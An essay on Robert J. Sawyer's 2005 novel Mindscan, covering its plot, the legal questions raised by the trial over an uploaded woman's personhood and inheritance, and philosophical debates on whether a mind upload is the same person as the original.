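# Robert J. Sawyer's Mindscan (2005): uploaded copies and legal personhood

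## What happens in Mindscan, and how does its copying process work?

*Mindscan* is a 2005 science fiction novel by the Canadian writer Robert J. Sawyer. In 2045, a company called Immortex sells rich and mostly elderly customers a copy of their own mind inside an android body. The copy goes home and takes over the customer's name, property and legal rights, while the customer, still alive, retires to the Moon for good. The main character, Jake Sullivan, buys the procedure to escape an inherited brain disease, and afterward the original and the copy each narrate their own part of the story. Much of the rest takes place in a courtroom, where another customer's son argues that his mother is dead and that the android with her memories is somebody else.

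Sawyer, from Ottawa, has published 25 novels and won science fiction's two best-known prizes, the Nebula Award for *The Terminal Experiment* and the Hugo Award for *Hominids*. His later honours include a lifetime achievement prize from Canada's Aurora Awards in 2013 and the Robert A. Heinlein Award in 2017, according to Locus' *Robert J. Sawyer* (2023).

### From "Shed Skin" to Mindscan

Sawyer developed the novel from his short story "Shed Skin", which he wrote in 2002 for an anthology honouring the Toronto science fiction bookshop where he had once worked. The anthology had a print run of only 400 copies. The magazine *Analog* reprinted the story in early 2004. The story won the magazine's award for the best short story of the year and was a Hugo finalist.

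By then Sawyer had already sold the longer version. His pitch, which he reproduces in *Novel Outline* (Sawyer, 2003), is about a page long and has the working title *Skins*. Its list of themes begins with the "legal battles surrounding the concept of uploaded consciousness" and the transfer of personhood and property to the copy, so the lawsuit was part of the plan from the start. Later themes include whether a biological version of someone is in any way better than an electronic one, the psychology of being practically immortal, and the laws on assisted suicide and abortion that would stop anyone from disposing of the discarded bodies. Sawyer has no law degree (he studied broadcasting), but he told Willmetts, in *SF Crowsnest Interview with Robert J. Sawyer*, that realistic science fiction has to take lawyers into account. His example was the flying car, which he thinks fails because of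 liability rather than engineering.

The pitch kept the short story's characters, a young man named George and an 82-year-old woman named Kathryn, both in new android bodies. The finished book shares no characters or settings with the story, though it still pairs a younger man with a woman in her eighties. Sawyer wanted the story and novel to have "separate lives of their own", which he thought fitting for the subject. Tor Books paid him his largest advance up to then. According to Sawyer's web page for *Mindscan*, the hardcover came out in April 2005 and the paperback in January 2006. The novel won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award for the best science fiction novel of the year in 2006.

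### The Immortex process

An *upload* is a mind copied from a scanned brain and run on artificial hardware, which in this novel is always inside an android body. The *original* is the biological person, who goes on living after the company Immortex scans them. The novel's slang for an original is "shed skin", which implies, in line with the company's position, that the person has moved into the upload and left the old body behind.

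The process begins with a scan, though exactly what it records is a little unclear. Sawyer (2008) told a student in *Mindscan posthumanism questions* that it copies the quantum-mechanical states of the brain's microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. He borrowed this idea from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, whose much-disputed theory places consciousness in those tubes. In the novel, the cognitive scientist Andrew Porter makes a more modest claim when he testifies for Immortex. According to *Origination vs Continuation* (Bhandari, 2025), he says that nobody can scan the configuration of the brain's "cellular automata" (simple units that switch state according to what their neighbours are doing), but that it is possible to record how every neuron connects to the others. If Penrose and Hameroff were right, a perfect record of those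 connections could still leave out consciousness.

Immortex then creates the new brain. According to the company's sales pitch, quoted in Bergstresser's (2013) review, also titled *Mindscan*, artificial brains "congeal out of quantum fog" and set into a "nanogel" with precisely the structure of the biological brain. The new brain does not wear out, and it cannot have a stroke or develop dementia. The book gives little more technical detail, and Stott, in *Book Review*, written for the online magazine Reflection's Edge, rightly called the fog vague. But it lets Sawyer get past a real objection, which Willett (2005) described in *Copying consciousness*. Some scientists think consciousness depends on quantum events that any attempt to observe would alter, so nobody could read a mind accurately enough to copy it. Sawyer assumes for the sake of the story that they are wrong. Willett noted that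 he also assumes nobody has built a conscious machine from scratch by 2045, so every artificial mind in the book began as a human one.

The third part is the body, an android that Immortex builds to look like the customer at an age he or she chooses, with a few improvements such as the removal of bald spots. Karen Bessarian, who is in her eighties, gets a body that looks thirty. The android does not breathe, eat or sleep, and it can survive a fall from an aeroplane if its parachute fails to open. Immortex promises to keep upgrading it as the technology improves.

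Living in an artificial body brings both gains and losses. In *Typical Passage*, an excerpt from the novel (Sawyer, 2005), the uploaded Jake tells his friends that he feels "a little low-res". His headaches and an old pain in his left ankle have gone. He used to be colour-blind and now sees colours he had never seen, but he is faintly aware of the pixels and has almost no sense of smell. His smile is slightly different, and when he is upset, it doesn't show. The blog post *Book Review* (2015) adds that uploads feel touch, heat and wind but neither pain nor air pressure, and complains that the selection looks arbitrary. It may be, although a first-generation product might well have such gaps.

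The scan copies the brain without harming it, so the original person is still there afterward. Immortex is open about this. John Sugiyama, who gives the sales talk, tells the audience that once the synthetic body is switched on "there will be two of you". He then asks which of the two they would rather call the real one, the frail one who cannot sleep through the night or the vigorous one with all its faculties. The question is an effective sales pitch, but it depends on listeners imagining themselves as the vigorous one.

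The last step is to remove the original from Earth. Before the scan, the customer agrees to transfer the legal rights of personhood to the copy. The original then moves permanently to High Eden, a luxury retirement village that Immortex runs on the far side of the Moon. Secondary accounts give two reasons for this. The 2015 blog post emphasizes the legal trouble that would follow if two people on Earth both claimed to be the same customer. Bergstresser emphasizes the psychological health of the copy, who must never meet the original. Both reasons serve the copy and the company, while the original gets a comfortable retirement.

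The bargain is tolerable for the usual customer, who is old or dying and has perhaps a year or two left. Sawyer told Willmetts that people in the novel normally upload at the end of their natural lives, and that he would do it himself at that point: "sure, why not?" The whole arrangement at High Eden depends on the originals dying soon, but Jake is 44.

### North America in 2045

Immortex operates in Canada, but most of its customers come from the United States, where conservative laws don't allow the process. Publishers Weekly's review of *Mindscan* describes Sawyer's Canada as a socially liberal haven from an America under fundamentalist Christian control. In the novel, Pat Buchanan, a conservative commentator who in reality ran for president three times and never won, is a former president. Same-sex marriage is illegal throughout the United States, and an invented Supreme Court case, *Littler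 v. Carvey*, bans abortion after the first two weeks of pregnancy. The *Book Club Guide* on Sawyer's website invites readers to discuss whether *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that protected abortion, was bound to be overturned.

Some of the novel's forecasts have held up better than others. In March 2015 the blog post mocked the one about marriage, and three months later the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. In 2022 the same court overturned *Roe*. In the novel, the actor Christopher Reeve, who was paralysed in a riding accident in 1995, is alive and walking again, but he died six months before the book appeared.

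The border matters to the plot because the novel's courtroom scenes take place in the United States. An upload who leaves Immortex's premises with full rights may have to defend them under another legal system that is hostile to uploads.

### The story

The novel opens in 2018. Jake, the teenage heir to a Canadian brewing fortune, is arguing with his father when his father has a stroke in front of him. Snyder (2005), in *Mindscan*, a review for the journal of the Science Fiction Research Association, gives the cause as Katerinsky's syndrome, an invented hereditary brain disease. Jake has it too. His father survives but spends almost thirty years in a vegetative or barely conscious state, which frightens Jake at least as much as death does. Because he might collapse at any moment, Jake avoids exertion and never lets his friendship with Rebecca Chong become anything more. Sawyer has said he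 was careful to keep Jake's ambition modest, so that he wants only an ordinary lifespan.

In 2045 he goes to the Immortex sales talk and meets Karen Bessarian, the very rich author of the *DinoWorld* children's books. Karen has a professional reason for wanting to live on, since copyright lasts for the author's life plus seventy years and she would keep hers for as long as she lived. Both sign up.

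After the scan the book has two narrators. The uploaded Jake goes home to Toronto. The original Jake wakes in his old body, with the same faulty blood vessels, and is furious when he realises that he is the one going to the Moon. The 2015 blog post is unsympathetic ("What did he think was going to happen?"), and Sugiyama had indeed told him. But Jake had listened to the talk expecting to be cured, and although both Jakes remember it, only the uploaded one was cured.

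The uploaded Jake is disappointed too, by how people treat him. He takes the subway to a small party at Rebecca's penthouse, and the passengers stare at him. Rebecca steps back when he leans in for their usual kiss. Another friend, Sabrina, who always hugs him, does not. Rudy, an old hiking companion, asks whether he has super strength, and for a while they all make jokes. Rebecca hardly looks at him all evening. When he tells her quietly that it is still him, she answers "Yeah" and "Sure". On the way home he realizes he cannot recall anyone calling him Jake. His dog growls at him at the door, and he growls back. Bergstresser says the dog growled because Jake no longer smells right. His mother is uneasy with him as well.

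It is the best scene among the published excerpts because nobody in it makes an argument. The friends keep their distance without any theory of what he is. According to the 2015 post, such hostility is implausible in a society that grew up on likeable film robots, but Rebecca is meeting something that says it is Jake, not just any robot.

The uploaded Jake finds company with the uploaded Karen, and they become lovers despite the limits of their artificial bodies and an age gap of about forty years that no longer shows. In a line that Snyder quotes, one character complains of "plastic and Teflon rubbing together". Then the original Karen dies at High Eden, less than a week after the copying. Her son, Tyler Horowitz, sues for his inheritance, and the resulting trial over whether the uploaded Karen is legally Karen fills a large part of the book.

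While Jake sits beside her through the trial, he begins to hear a voice in his head that is his own. Kirkus Reviews' review of *Mindscan* identifies what he hears as the thoughts of other Jakes. He comes to suspect that Immortex has made more copies of him than the one he paid for, and that he is somehow connected to them.

On the Moon, the original Jake learns that a doctor on Earth has found a cure for his condition. Immortex lets the doctor fly up and operate, and the operation succeeds. Jake now has no reason to be at High Eden and, by Bergstresser's estimate, forty more years to spend there among the elderly. When he first arrived, he thought of himself as having moved in, with "no moving out", but now he asks to go home. The company refuses, saying his return would be too complicated legally because another man already holds his name and rights.

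The original Jake had consented to all of it, but he had expected to die soon, and the contract made no allowance for his getting well. His anger builds until he takes hostages on the Moon and demands his personhood back. The publisher's jacket copy, reproduced on Sawyer's *Blurbs* page, gives away this turn. The crisis brings the two Jakes face to face, which the system existed to prevent. The meeting goes disastrously, and Snyder describes this last part of the plot as violent.

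The uploaded Jake was right about the voices. Gabriel Smythe has been experimenting on illegal copies of his mind to learn how minds work. The blog post complains that Sawyer resolves this abruptly and that there is no real malice behind it. A telescope built to search for alien civilisations beams another copy of Jake, as a radio signal, towards an inhabited planet, with no guarantee that anyone there will know how to build him a body. Even Canada is not liberal enough for some of the characters, and the book closes on a colony of "misfits" on Mars. The *Book Club Guide* leaves readers to decide whether they are pilgrims or people whom society has found a new way to segregate.

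### Reception

Reviewers mostly agreed about what kind of book *Mindscan* is, but differed on whether they liked that kind of book. The novel often stops for discussion, with long passages on Penrose, the philosophers John Searle and Daniel Dennett, and the psychologist Julian Jaynes, and it has an annotated reading list at the back. Snyder thoroughly enjoyed this, called the novel a "Hard SF reader's delight" (hard SF is science fiction that tries to keep its science plausible), and thought it deeper and wider than Sawyer's earlier books on related ideas. Publishers Weekly praised the tight plotting and philosophical speculation but found "few surprises". The website SF Site, which Sawyer quotes in his own *Review Excerpts*, gave the strongest praise, calling it his most ambitious work to date.

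Kirkus Reviews was openly irritated by the same passages. Its reviewer called the book a slow essay on consciousness "pretending to be an SF novel of ideas" and recommended it to "die-hard fans only". Stott was kinder about the research and thought the short cliffhanger chapters kept readers interested. But she found the characters puppet-like and objected that they go mad, die or give away secrets whenever the plot requires it, which is a fair description of the second half.

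Christian Sauvé's review, *Mindscan, Robert J. Sawyer*, is mixed. Sauvé, who regularly buys Sawyer's hardcovers, considered the novel a return to form after a weak trilogy. He admired how completely it works through its one idea but disliked the banal dialogue and bad jokes. He guessed part of the plot as soon as he read that the originals would be going to the Moon. He found the ending too easy, in a "no man, no problem" way, though he thought the epilogue almost made up for it.

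## How does the novel's court decide whether the uploaded Karen is the legal person?

The uploaded Karen's claim to be Karen starts with the contract in which every Immortex customer signs over the rights of personhood to the copy. The upload therefore wakes up owning the customer's name, house and bank accounts. According to Bhandari, nobody had challenged such a transfer until Karen's son did. Heirs were the most likely to object, but they had nothing to claim until an original died.

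A person can sell a house, give away royalties or authorise somebody else to sign cheques. But American law doesn't let anyone transfer legal personhood by contract, as Immortex's customers try to do, any more than it lets people sell themselves into slavery. The nearest lawful arrangement would be a power of attorney, with the upload acting in the original's name, but that ends when the person who granted it dies, so Karen's would have ended just when it was needed. The upload might also be ineligible for personhood. Marinotti and Lubin (2021), writing about the television series *Upload*, discuss how existing doctrine could deny personhood to uploaded minds even if they were as conscious and creative as living people. And a court in the novel's America, where uploading is unlawful, would have little reason to stretch the law for a customer who went to Canada to avoid it.

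### The lawsuit

When the original Karen dies at High Eden, her son, Tyler Horowitz, takes her will to a probate court and asks it to declare her dead and give him her property. The uploaded Karen answers that she is alive, so there is no estate to distribute.

Tyler's suit is almost certainly a probate case. Snyder's review of *Mindscan* puts it in probate court, and Bhandari, Stott and the publisher's jacket text all describe a fight over a will or an inheritance. Bergstresser, in *Mindscan Science Fiction Insights into the Future of Selfhood*, instead says that Tyler sues for copyright infringement because the uploaded Karen has decided to continue her book series. The mistake is understandable. If Karen is dead and Tyler is her heir, he owns the *DinoWorld* copyrights, and an android who publishes a new *DinoWorld* book without his permission infringes them. But he would have to win in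 probate first. A copyright suit after that could involve a lot of money, since Karen is offered a $100 million advance for her next novel.

According to the jacket text, Tyler complains that his mother has deprived him of his inheritance by uploading. His complaint is understandable but has almost no legal weight, because in nearly every American state parents may leave an adult child nothing. Tyler has no claim on a living mother's money, so his whole case depends on her being dead.

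### What happens to the copyrights

The ruling determines who controls the copyrights to Karen's books and when they expire. If the court finds that Karen died in 2045, Tyler controls *DinoWorld* until the end of 2115, because copyright lasts for seventy years after the author's death. After that, anyone may print the books or write sequels to them. If the court finds that she is alive, the seventy years haven't begun. The uploaded Karen tells Jake that they both expect to be around in a thousand years. If her android body failed in 3045, her copyrights would run to the end of 3115, and Tyler would never have owned them.

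Karen intended this. Stott's *Book Review* describes her as an author who won't let her work lapse into the public domain. One Goodreads reviewer of *Mindscan* disliked her for it and found it ironic that she later accuses her son of greed.

Even if Karen won, a real court might not let her keep her copyrights for as long as she lives. The US Constitution allows Congress to grant copyrights only for "limited Times", and a term tied to a life with no natural end is hard to call limited. Copyright law already covers authors that don't die, because a company counts as the author of work its employees produce. Those copyrights generally last 95 years from publication, however long the company survives. A judge could rule that Karen is alive and owns her house, but still give her copyrights a fixed term like a company's.

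### The arguments in court

The trial mixes two questions. The first is whether the uploaded Karen is a person at all, as opposed to a very good machine, and the second is whether she is Karen. Kirkus Reviews (2005) describes the case as a battle over the first question, while the 2015 blog post *Book Review* describes it as a battle over the second. She needs to win on both, because a court could accept that she thinks, feels and deserves every protection of the law, and still deny her Karen's money.

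Tyler's best argument is that the copy is not Karen. "There is no continuity of personhood," he says, because the original and the copy have had divergent experiences. In his view, the copy is no more his mother than his mother's identical twin would be. Since a twin is a person, this argument doesn't require him to deny that the copy is one too.

The argument from divergent experiences is weak. The original Karen died less than a week after the scan. A week on the Moon didn't stop her from being Tyler's mother, so it is unclear why a week in an android body should. The twin comparison isn't quite fair either, because a twin would share Karen's genes but none of her memories, whereas the uploaded Karen remembers Tyler's childhood as his mother. Stott noticed that opponents of human cloning have used many of the same arguments, and the twin comparison fits a clone much better. But Tyler is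 right that two people can be extremely alike and still be two people. For several days there were two Karens, and either could have sold the house without the other knowing.

Karen's side relies on the continuity of her memory and character, which is also what Immortex sells. Sugiyama tells customers that the mind is software and the brain is only its hardware. Another of the company's scientists says that the body replaces all its atoms every seven years, and asks whether you are still you. The seven-year figure is a myth, as the body renews its parts at very different rates and most nerve cells in the cortex last a lifetime. Even if it were true, it would only show that people can survive a gradual change of material that leaves no second body behind. Immortex builds the new body all at once, and the original is still alive afterwards.

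Courts use memory as evidence of who somebody is. In the Tichborne case of the 1870s, a butcher claimed to be the missing heir to an English title, and it counted heavily against him that he couldn't speak French, which the real heir had grown up speaking. But the court had to decide whether he was the same man who had gone missing, and an impostor with perfect French would still have been an impostor. In Karen's case, everyone already knows which body is which. Her lawyer has to persuade the jury that having Karen's memories *makes* someone Karen, a much bigger claim that philosophers still dispute.

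The scientific testimony can't establish that the uploaded Karen is Karen rather than a copy of her. Andrew Porter, the Immortex witness, admits that the scan misses the brain's "cellular automata". If those matter, the upload may not even be a good copy. Even if they don't, his testimony shows only that she is an excellent copy, which is consistent with Tyler's claim that she is a copy. Porter also has an interest in the outcome, because his company would have nothing to sell if she lost.

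Lawyers in the novel also argue over the fact that androids don't dream, a detail the Bookloons review in Sawyer's *Review Excerpts* found fascinating. It is a poor argument. Some people never remember a dream, and some common antidepressants suppress the stage of sleep that produces the most vivid ones, yet nobody suggests taking away these people's property. Hubbard (2011) proposed in *Do Androids Dream?* that a machine should count as a legal person if it is capable of complex thought and communication, has a sense of itself and a plan for its life that it cares about, and can live in a community with others. The test doesn't require dreaming. The uploaded Karen would easily pass it, since she writes novels, guards her copyrights and has fallen in love.

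At most, Tyler's side could use the missing dreams to raise a doubt about accuracy. Snyder mentions that the novel discusses how sleep helps fix memories in place. A mind that never sleeps might therefore remember things differently over time, which would be a reason to worry about Karen in fifty years.

The argument from individuation is harder to dismiss. In embryology, individuation is the point after which an embryo can no longer split into identical twins, about two weeks after fertilisation. *Littler v. Carvey*, the novel's abortion ruling, draws its line at the same point. One defence of that line is that there can't be a particular person until it is settled whether there will be one or two. By that reasoning, the uploaded Karen might not qualify, because Immortex could copy her again. But the scanner could copy anyone, including Tyler and the judge, and nobody would conclude that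 they had stopped being people. A more sensible reading is that a person begins when there is one definite individual. The uploaded Karen meets that standard from the moment Immortex switches her on, but as a new individual, so it doesn't help her in probate.

Her lawyer, an African-American civil-rights attorney, compares her case with earlier civil rights movements. The Edmonton Journal's reviewer made similar comparisons, including with Dred Scott and the Persons Case. Scott was an enslaved man who sued for his freedom and lost in 1857, when the US Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens. The Persons Case established in 1929 that Canadian women were "persons" who could sit in the Senate. These cases are a good reason to distrust a court that is sure a certain kind of body can't belong to a person. However, they have no bearing on Tyler's main point, because neither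 involved a dispute over who the claimants were or a claim to a dead woman's house.

The comparison may also have been hard for a jury to sympathize with. Uploading is very expensive, and Bhandari points to the resentment in the novel that only the rich can live for ever. Sawyer asks readers of the *Book Club Guide* whether Karen's money helped or hurt her.

### The verdict

Karen evidently loses. In the guide, Sawyer asks whether the jury's verdict was just and says that "if Karen had won her case," Tyler would have inherited nothing and she would have outlived all her descendants. The ending doesn't suggest that she wins on appeal either, since some of the characters leave Earth for Mars.

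If the uploaded Karen lost, the reason would matter more to other uploads than the result. If uploads aren't persons, she can own nothing, including her fee for the next book, and the uploaded Jake has no right to his home in Toronto. If she is a person but isn't Karen, she leaves court poor but free, and could take a new name and write a new series unrelated to *DinoWorld*. Tyler's twin-sister argument supports only this milder outcome, and he had the better case on that narrower point.

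Another jury might well have disagreed. UC Santa Barbara's *When brain leaves body does identity move* describes a 2023 study, led by the psychologist John Protzko, of whether people think a debt follows the mind or stays with the body when the two are separated. The answer depended on who was asked. Even those cases were simpler than Karen's, because the mind left the first body instead of continuing in both. Goodreads reviewers of the novel were also divided. One began by assuming that the flesh-and-blood Karen was the real one but had doubts by the end, while another argued against Karen throughout the trial and never changed their mind.

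### How much law is there in the trial?

The 2015 blog post's main complaint about the novel is that the trial is unconvincing. During cross-examination, Karen's side springs a surprise that the judge already knew about but Tyler's lawyers didn't. The judge sustains and overrules objections at odd moments. Worst of all, the arguments are emotional and philosophical and "practically free of legal content". Stott adds that cases come to trial too fast.

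Most of this criticism is fair. Both sides in an American civil case generally have to disclose their evidence beforehand so that neither is surprised at trial. The missing law is a bigger loss, because some of it would have made good drama. Most American states define death as the permanent end of breathing and circulation, or of all the functions of the entire brain. With a death certificate from High Eden, Tyler's lawyer could have rested his case quickly. Karen's lawyer would have had to argue that her brain's functions never ended because they continued in an artificial brain. The trial also leaves a great deal to the jury. Jurors can decide whether the uploaded Karen has Karen's memories, but a judge would normally decide whether those memories make her Karen in law.

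Still, some philosophy belongs in this courtroom. Nobody who wrote those definitions of death was thinking about uploads, and when statutes don't settle a question, judges have to reason from principle and analogy. Snyder thought the result "an excellent courtroom drama", but Kirkus Reviews called it "tedious" and "histrionic".

Like several Goodreads reviewers, the blogger was reminded of the *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "The Measure of a Man", and thought the episode handled the issues much better. In it, a scientist wants to take the android Data apart for research, and Data has to establish that he is a sentient being who can refuse. The episode is more focused, but its case is easier. Data isn't a copy of anyone and isn't claiming anyone's house, so the court only has to decide what he is. Sawyer's court also has to decide who Karen is, and most of the confusion in the trial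 comes from treating these as the same question.

### Can the original Jake take back his consent?

The uploaded Jake sits beside Karen throughout the trial and wants her to win, although her victory would hurt the original Jake, who is on the Moon. If the contract transferred Karen's legal identity to the android, it transferred Jake's too, and the original Jake is a living human being with no legal existence. But if Tyler is right, the original Jake is still Jake Sullivan, and Immortex is holding him prisoner while someone else lives in his home. An American verdict wouldn't bind a court in Canada, where Jake comes from, but his lawyers would certainly cite it.

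Bhandari writes that the original Jake sues to reclaim his identity, but according to the jacket text he takes hostages instead. No court therefore considers his claim, which might have been a better case than Karen's.

The argument against Jake is that he agreed to the deal as a competent adult, after Sugiyama told him plainly that there would be two of him. Several readers have no patience with him on this point. One Goodreads reviewer gave up on the novel after a few chapters because the deal does nothing for the man who signs it, whose blood vessels are as dangerous afterward as before. Jake also can't get out of the deal by saying that he didn't foresee every consequence, because hardly anyone who signs a contract does and the law doesn't require it.

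Jake's cure gives him a better argument. Courts sometimes release people from a contract when an event that neither side allowed for destroys its purpose, and High Eden was meant for people who were about to die. Immortex would reply that a cure was conceivable. Bergstresser says that Jake had waited years for one before he gave up and signed, so he knew better than most customers that it might come and could have asked for a clause about it.

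But the contract's purpose matters less than how Immortex is enforcing it. The usual remedy for breaking a contract is money. Courts are very reluctant to force people to carry out personal promises, and they would not let a private company confine a healthy man for forty years because he once said he would stay. Patients who consent to surgery can change their minds on the way to the operating theatre. Jake's promise to remain on the Moon was even more serious, and he should have been able to withdraw it, even if he then owed Immortex compensation.

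The original Jake's right to leave doesn't determine who gets the house in Toronto. The uploaded Jake remembers signing the same contract, has kept his side of it and has nowhere else to live. If the original took everything back, he would do to the upload what Immortex had done to him. One of them would have needed a new name, but they could have divided the brewing fortune and both lived very comfortably.

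## Is the uploaded Jake the same person as the man who was scanned?

The two Jakes could have divided the fortune without settling which of them, if either, was the man who walked into Immortex. That is a question of *personal identity*, which concerns what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another time, rather than just exactly like them. Philosophers have argued about it since the seventeenth century, and since 2009 some have used *Mindscan* to do so.

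The philosophical attention to Jake's case is mostly due to Susan Schneider, an American philosopher of mind. She edited the anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (2009) and wrote its chapter "Mindscan: Transcending and Enhancing the Human Brain". Ratneshwar's "Science Fiction and Philosophy", an article about the anthology for the University of Pennsylvania, where Schneider then taught, describes how she uses the novel as a thought experiment, an imagined case that tests a theory by showing what it implies. Schneider returned to Jake ten years later in "Getting a Mindscan", a chapter of her book *Artificial You*. The magazine *Nautilus* published an excerpt from the book that recounts his story.

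### Schneider's use of Jake's decision

In her *Mindscan* chapter, Schneider challenges transhumanism, a movement that wants people to use technology to become far more intelligent and live almost for ever. She first asks whether the person who enjoys these benefits would still be the person who signed up for them.

Jake assumes so. Lying in the scanning tube, he thinks about the years ahead and the extra hours he will gain by never sleeping. A few seconds later a doctor tells him he can come out. He pats his chest, feels it rise and fall, and realises that the cured Jake is somebody else: "this me is still doomed." (Schneider gives him a brain tumour instead of faulty blood vessels, but her argument doesn't depend on it.)

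Jake had accepted the theory behind Sugiyama's sales talk, which Schneider calls *patternism*. It holds that a person is a pattern of mental organisation and survives wherever that pattern continues. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom she quotes, compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which stays even though the water is always changing. In the version Schneider examines, the mind is the program the brain runs, so Jake would survive in an artificial brain that organised his senses, memory, attention and reasoning in the same way.

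Patternism is a modern form of the old and respectable view that people continue to exist through psychological continuity. The philosopher Olson explains why that view seems to favour uploads. Your mental life today resembles yesterday's and was caused by it, just as the upload's mental life resembles yours and was caused by it through the scanner. The upload is therefore you if survival requires only this kind of continuity.

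### The reduplication problem

The trouble is that the same reasoning applies to the man in the tube. Schneider calls this the *reduplication problem*, and it goes as follows:

1. The original Jake continues the pattern of the man before the scan, so patternism implies that he is that man.
2. The uploaded Jake continues the same pattern, so patternism implies that he is that man too.
3. If A is identical to B, and B is identical to C, then A is identical to C. So the original Jake is the uploaded Jake.
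4. But one of them is on the Moon and the other is in Toronto, and either could die while the other lived. They are two people.
5. At least one of the first two claims is therefore false. Patternism implies both, so patternism is false.

Patternism has to allow for gradual change, because Jake's pattern changes even between breakfast and lunch. Both Jakes changed gradually from the same starting point, so a patternist can't solve the problem by saying that their patterns stop matching once they have different experiences. The problem also exists before they diverge. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, imagines a thousand replicas waking at the same instant in identical rooms. Their minds match perfectly, yet there are already a thousand of them. Schneider's argument is therefore better than the one Karen's son used in court, which relied on divergent experiences.

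The argument is valid, but it shows only that one of the two claims is false, not which one. The upload could still be Jake, and the man on the Moon only a "shed skin". Schneider needs another premise to reach her own conclusion.

She also appeals to continuity in space and time. In the Nautilus excerpt she asks readers to picture a life as a line on a graph of place against time. The original Jake's line is unbroken, since he enters the laboratory, leaves it and flies to the Moon. The upload's line would run through Jake's first four decades and then jump to a different body. She concludes that the man on the Moon is the true Jake Sullivan and the android is "an unwitting impostor".

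Schneider suggests that the pattern may be *essential* to Jake, meaning that he can't exist without it, but not *sufficient*, because something else could have the same pattern without being him. His father's body outlived most of his father's mind by nearly thirty years, and if the pattern is essential, Jake had good reason to dread that as much as death. But the scan couldn't save him from it, because on Schneider's view the upload is someone else who resembles him. Jake gave that person his home, his friends and his name, and he still had the faulty blood vessels.

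She admits that her extra condition would ruin Immortex, because if Sugiyama had included it in his talk, only people who wanted a replacement for themselves would have signed. But a patternist can fairly ask why an unbroken path should matter so much. The patternist thinks a person is more like a song, which can remain the same without an unbroken path, than like a table or a bicycle, which can't.

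### Could a person be like a play?

Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, reject the comparison between a mind and a program. They argue that a program is abstract, like an equation, and has no place or date, whereas a mind has thoughts that occur at particular times and make things happen. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, likewise argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. Goldwater adds that the leading theories of personal identity all treat the mind as concrete, so none of them allows uploading.

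Walker accepts the comparison with books and builds his theory on it. A page may contain the word "the" twenty times, but English has only one word "the". Philosophers call the twenty occurrences *tokens* and the one word a *type*. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet*, a token, was lost long ago, but the play, a type, survives in other copies. Walker thinks "the same person" is ambiguous in the same way. On his view, the body determines which token someone is, and the psychology determines the type. An upload is therefore the same person as the original in the type sense but not in the token sense.

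Walker then argues that the part that is kept can be worth the loss, using an example similar to Jake's medical condition. Aliens tell you that within twelve hours a massive stroke will destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries. Only one of the two bodies may survive. Most of the people Walker asked chose the replica. To rule out noble motives, he stipulates that the chooser is selfish and would rather live with the damage than die. If such a person still chooses the replica, he says, they must expect to survive as the replica.

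This is the best defence of Jake's decision to be scanned. But Walker's aliens allow only one survivor, and Immortex leaves two. Walker says that when the original lives on, the original has the stronger claim to be the earlier person, because he is the same as that person in both type and token, while the replica is the same only in type. So even a philosopher who favours uploading would side with the man on the Moon, although Immortex gives Jake's name and house to the upload.

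The comparison with *Hamlet* also leaves out that Jake, unlike a paperback, minds being destroyed even if another copy of him exists. And after some time apart, the two Jakes are no longer exact copies of each other.

### Copying and gradual replacement

Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, argues that having the scan destroy the original body would leave only one Jake but wouldn't make the copy the same person as the original. If the copy isn't you when you survive the scan, your death wouldn't make it you, because who the copy is can't depend on whether someone else dies.

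According to the *closest-continuer* theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Chalmers (2014) explains in *Mind Uploading* that on this view the upload is you if the scan destroys your brain, while the biological survivor is you if it doesn't. Since the original Jake survives his scan, the theory makes him the real Jake. If the theory also lets an upload become the closest continuer later, the uploaded Karen was somebody else for her first days and became Karen when the original Karen died on the Moon, although nothing in her android body had changed.

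A more promising defence of uploading starts from slow replacement. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After 100 months, none of the biological brain is left. The man has talked, worked and remembered normally throughout, and it is hard to name a month in which he died. The same replacement could take a day, a minute or a second. If he survives all of these, it seems he should also survive an instant replacement of the whole brain.

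Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy must either both preserve the person or both fail to. Many people believe that only gradual replacement would preserve them and that scanning would merely make a copy. Wiley and Koene reply that even a replacement neuron sits tens of microns from the old one, so the neuron's function always jumps from one place to another. If a jump that small is harmless, they see no reason why a jump across the room should kill anyone. Gradual replacement is also faster than it sounds, since finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second. They specify that every method produces the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, so any cut-off in speed or distance would be arbitrary and undetectable.

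This largely repairs Immortex's bad argument about the body replacing its atoms. But identical products can have different histories. A forged banknote could match a real one atom for atom and still be a forgery. Chalmers thinks a sceptic's best reply is roughly that the intermediate stages, in which old and new parts work together, may be what allows a person to survive. People tend to say that a ship survives if its owners replace the planks one by one, but that a replica built from scratch is a new ship.

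The argument works equally well in reverse. In *Future Minds*, Schneider starts from the premise that the teleported copy isn't you and reasons back through the percentages of replacement until even mild replacement looks dangerous. She takes this as evidence that patternism is mistaken somewhere. Wiley and Koene prefer the more optimistic direction, but they prove only that the cases should get the same answer.

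The proof doesn't cover Jake's case anyway, because they limit it to procedures that destroy the original brain. If they are right, the upload would have been Jake had the scan killed him. For a scan that leaves him alive, they recommend a different idea, that one person can split into two.

### Surviving as two people

The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote the most influential version of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In a story that Walker quotes, Parfit regularly travels by a machine that scans his body, destroys it and builds a replica on Mars. One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. The attendant hands him a card explaining that the new scanner no longer destroys the traveller. Jake's scene in the tube, published twenty-one years later, is essentially the same. Parfit even adds that the scanner has damaged the traveller's heart, so he will die within days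 while the replica stays healthy.

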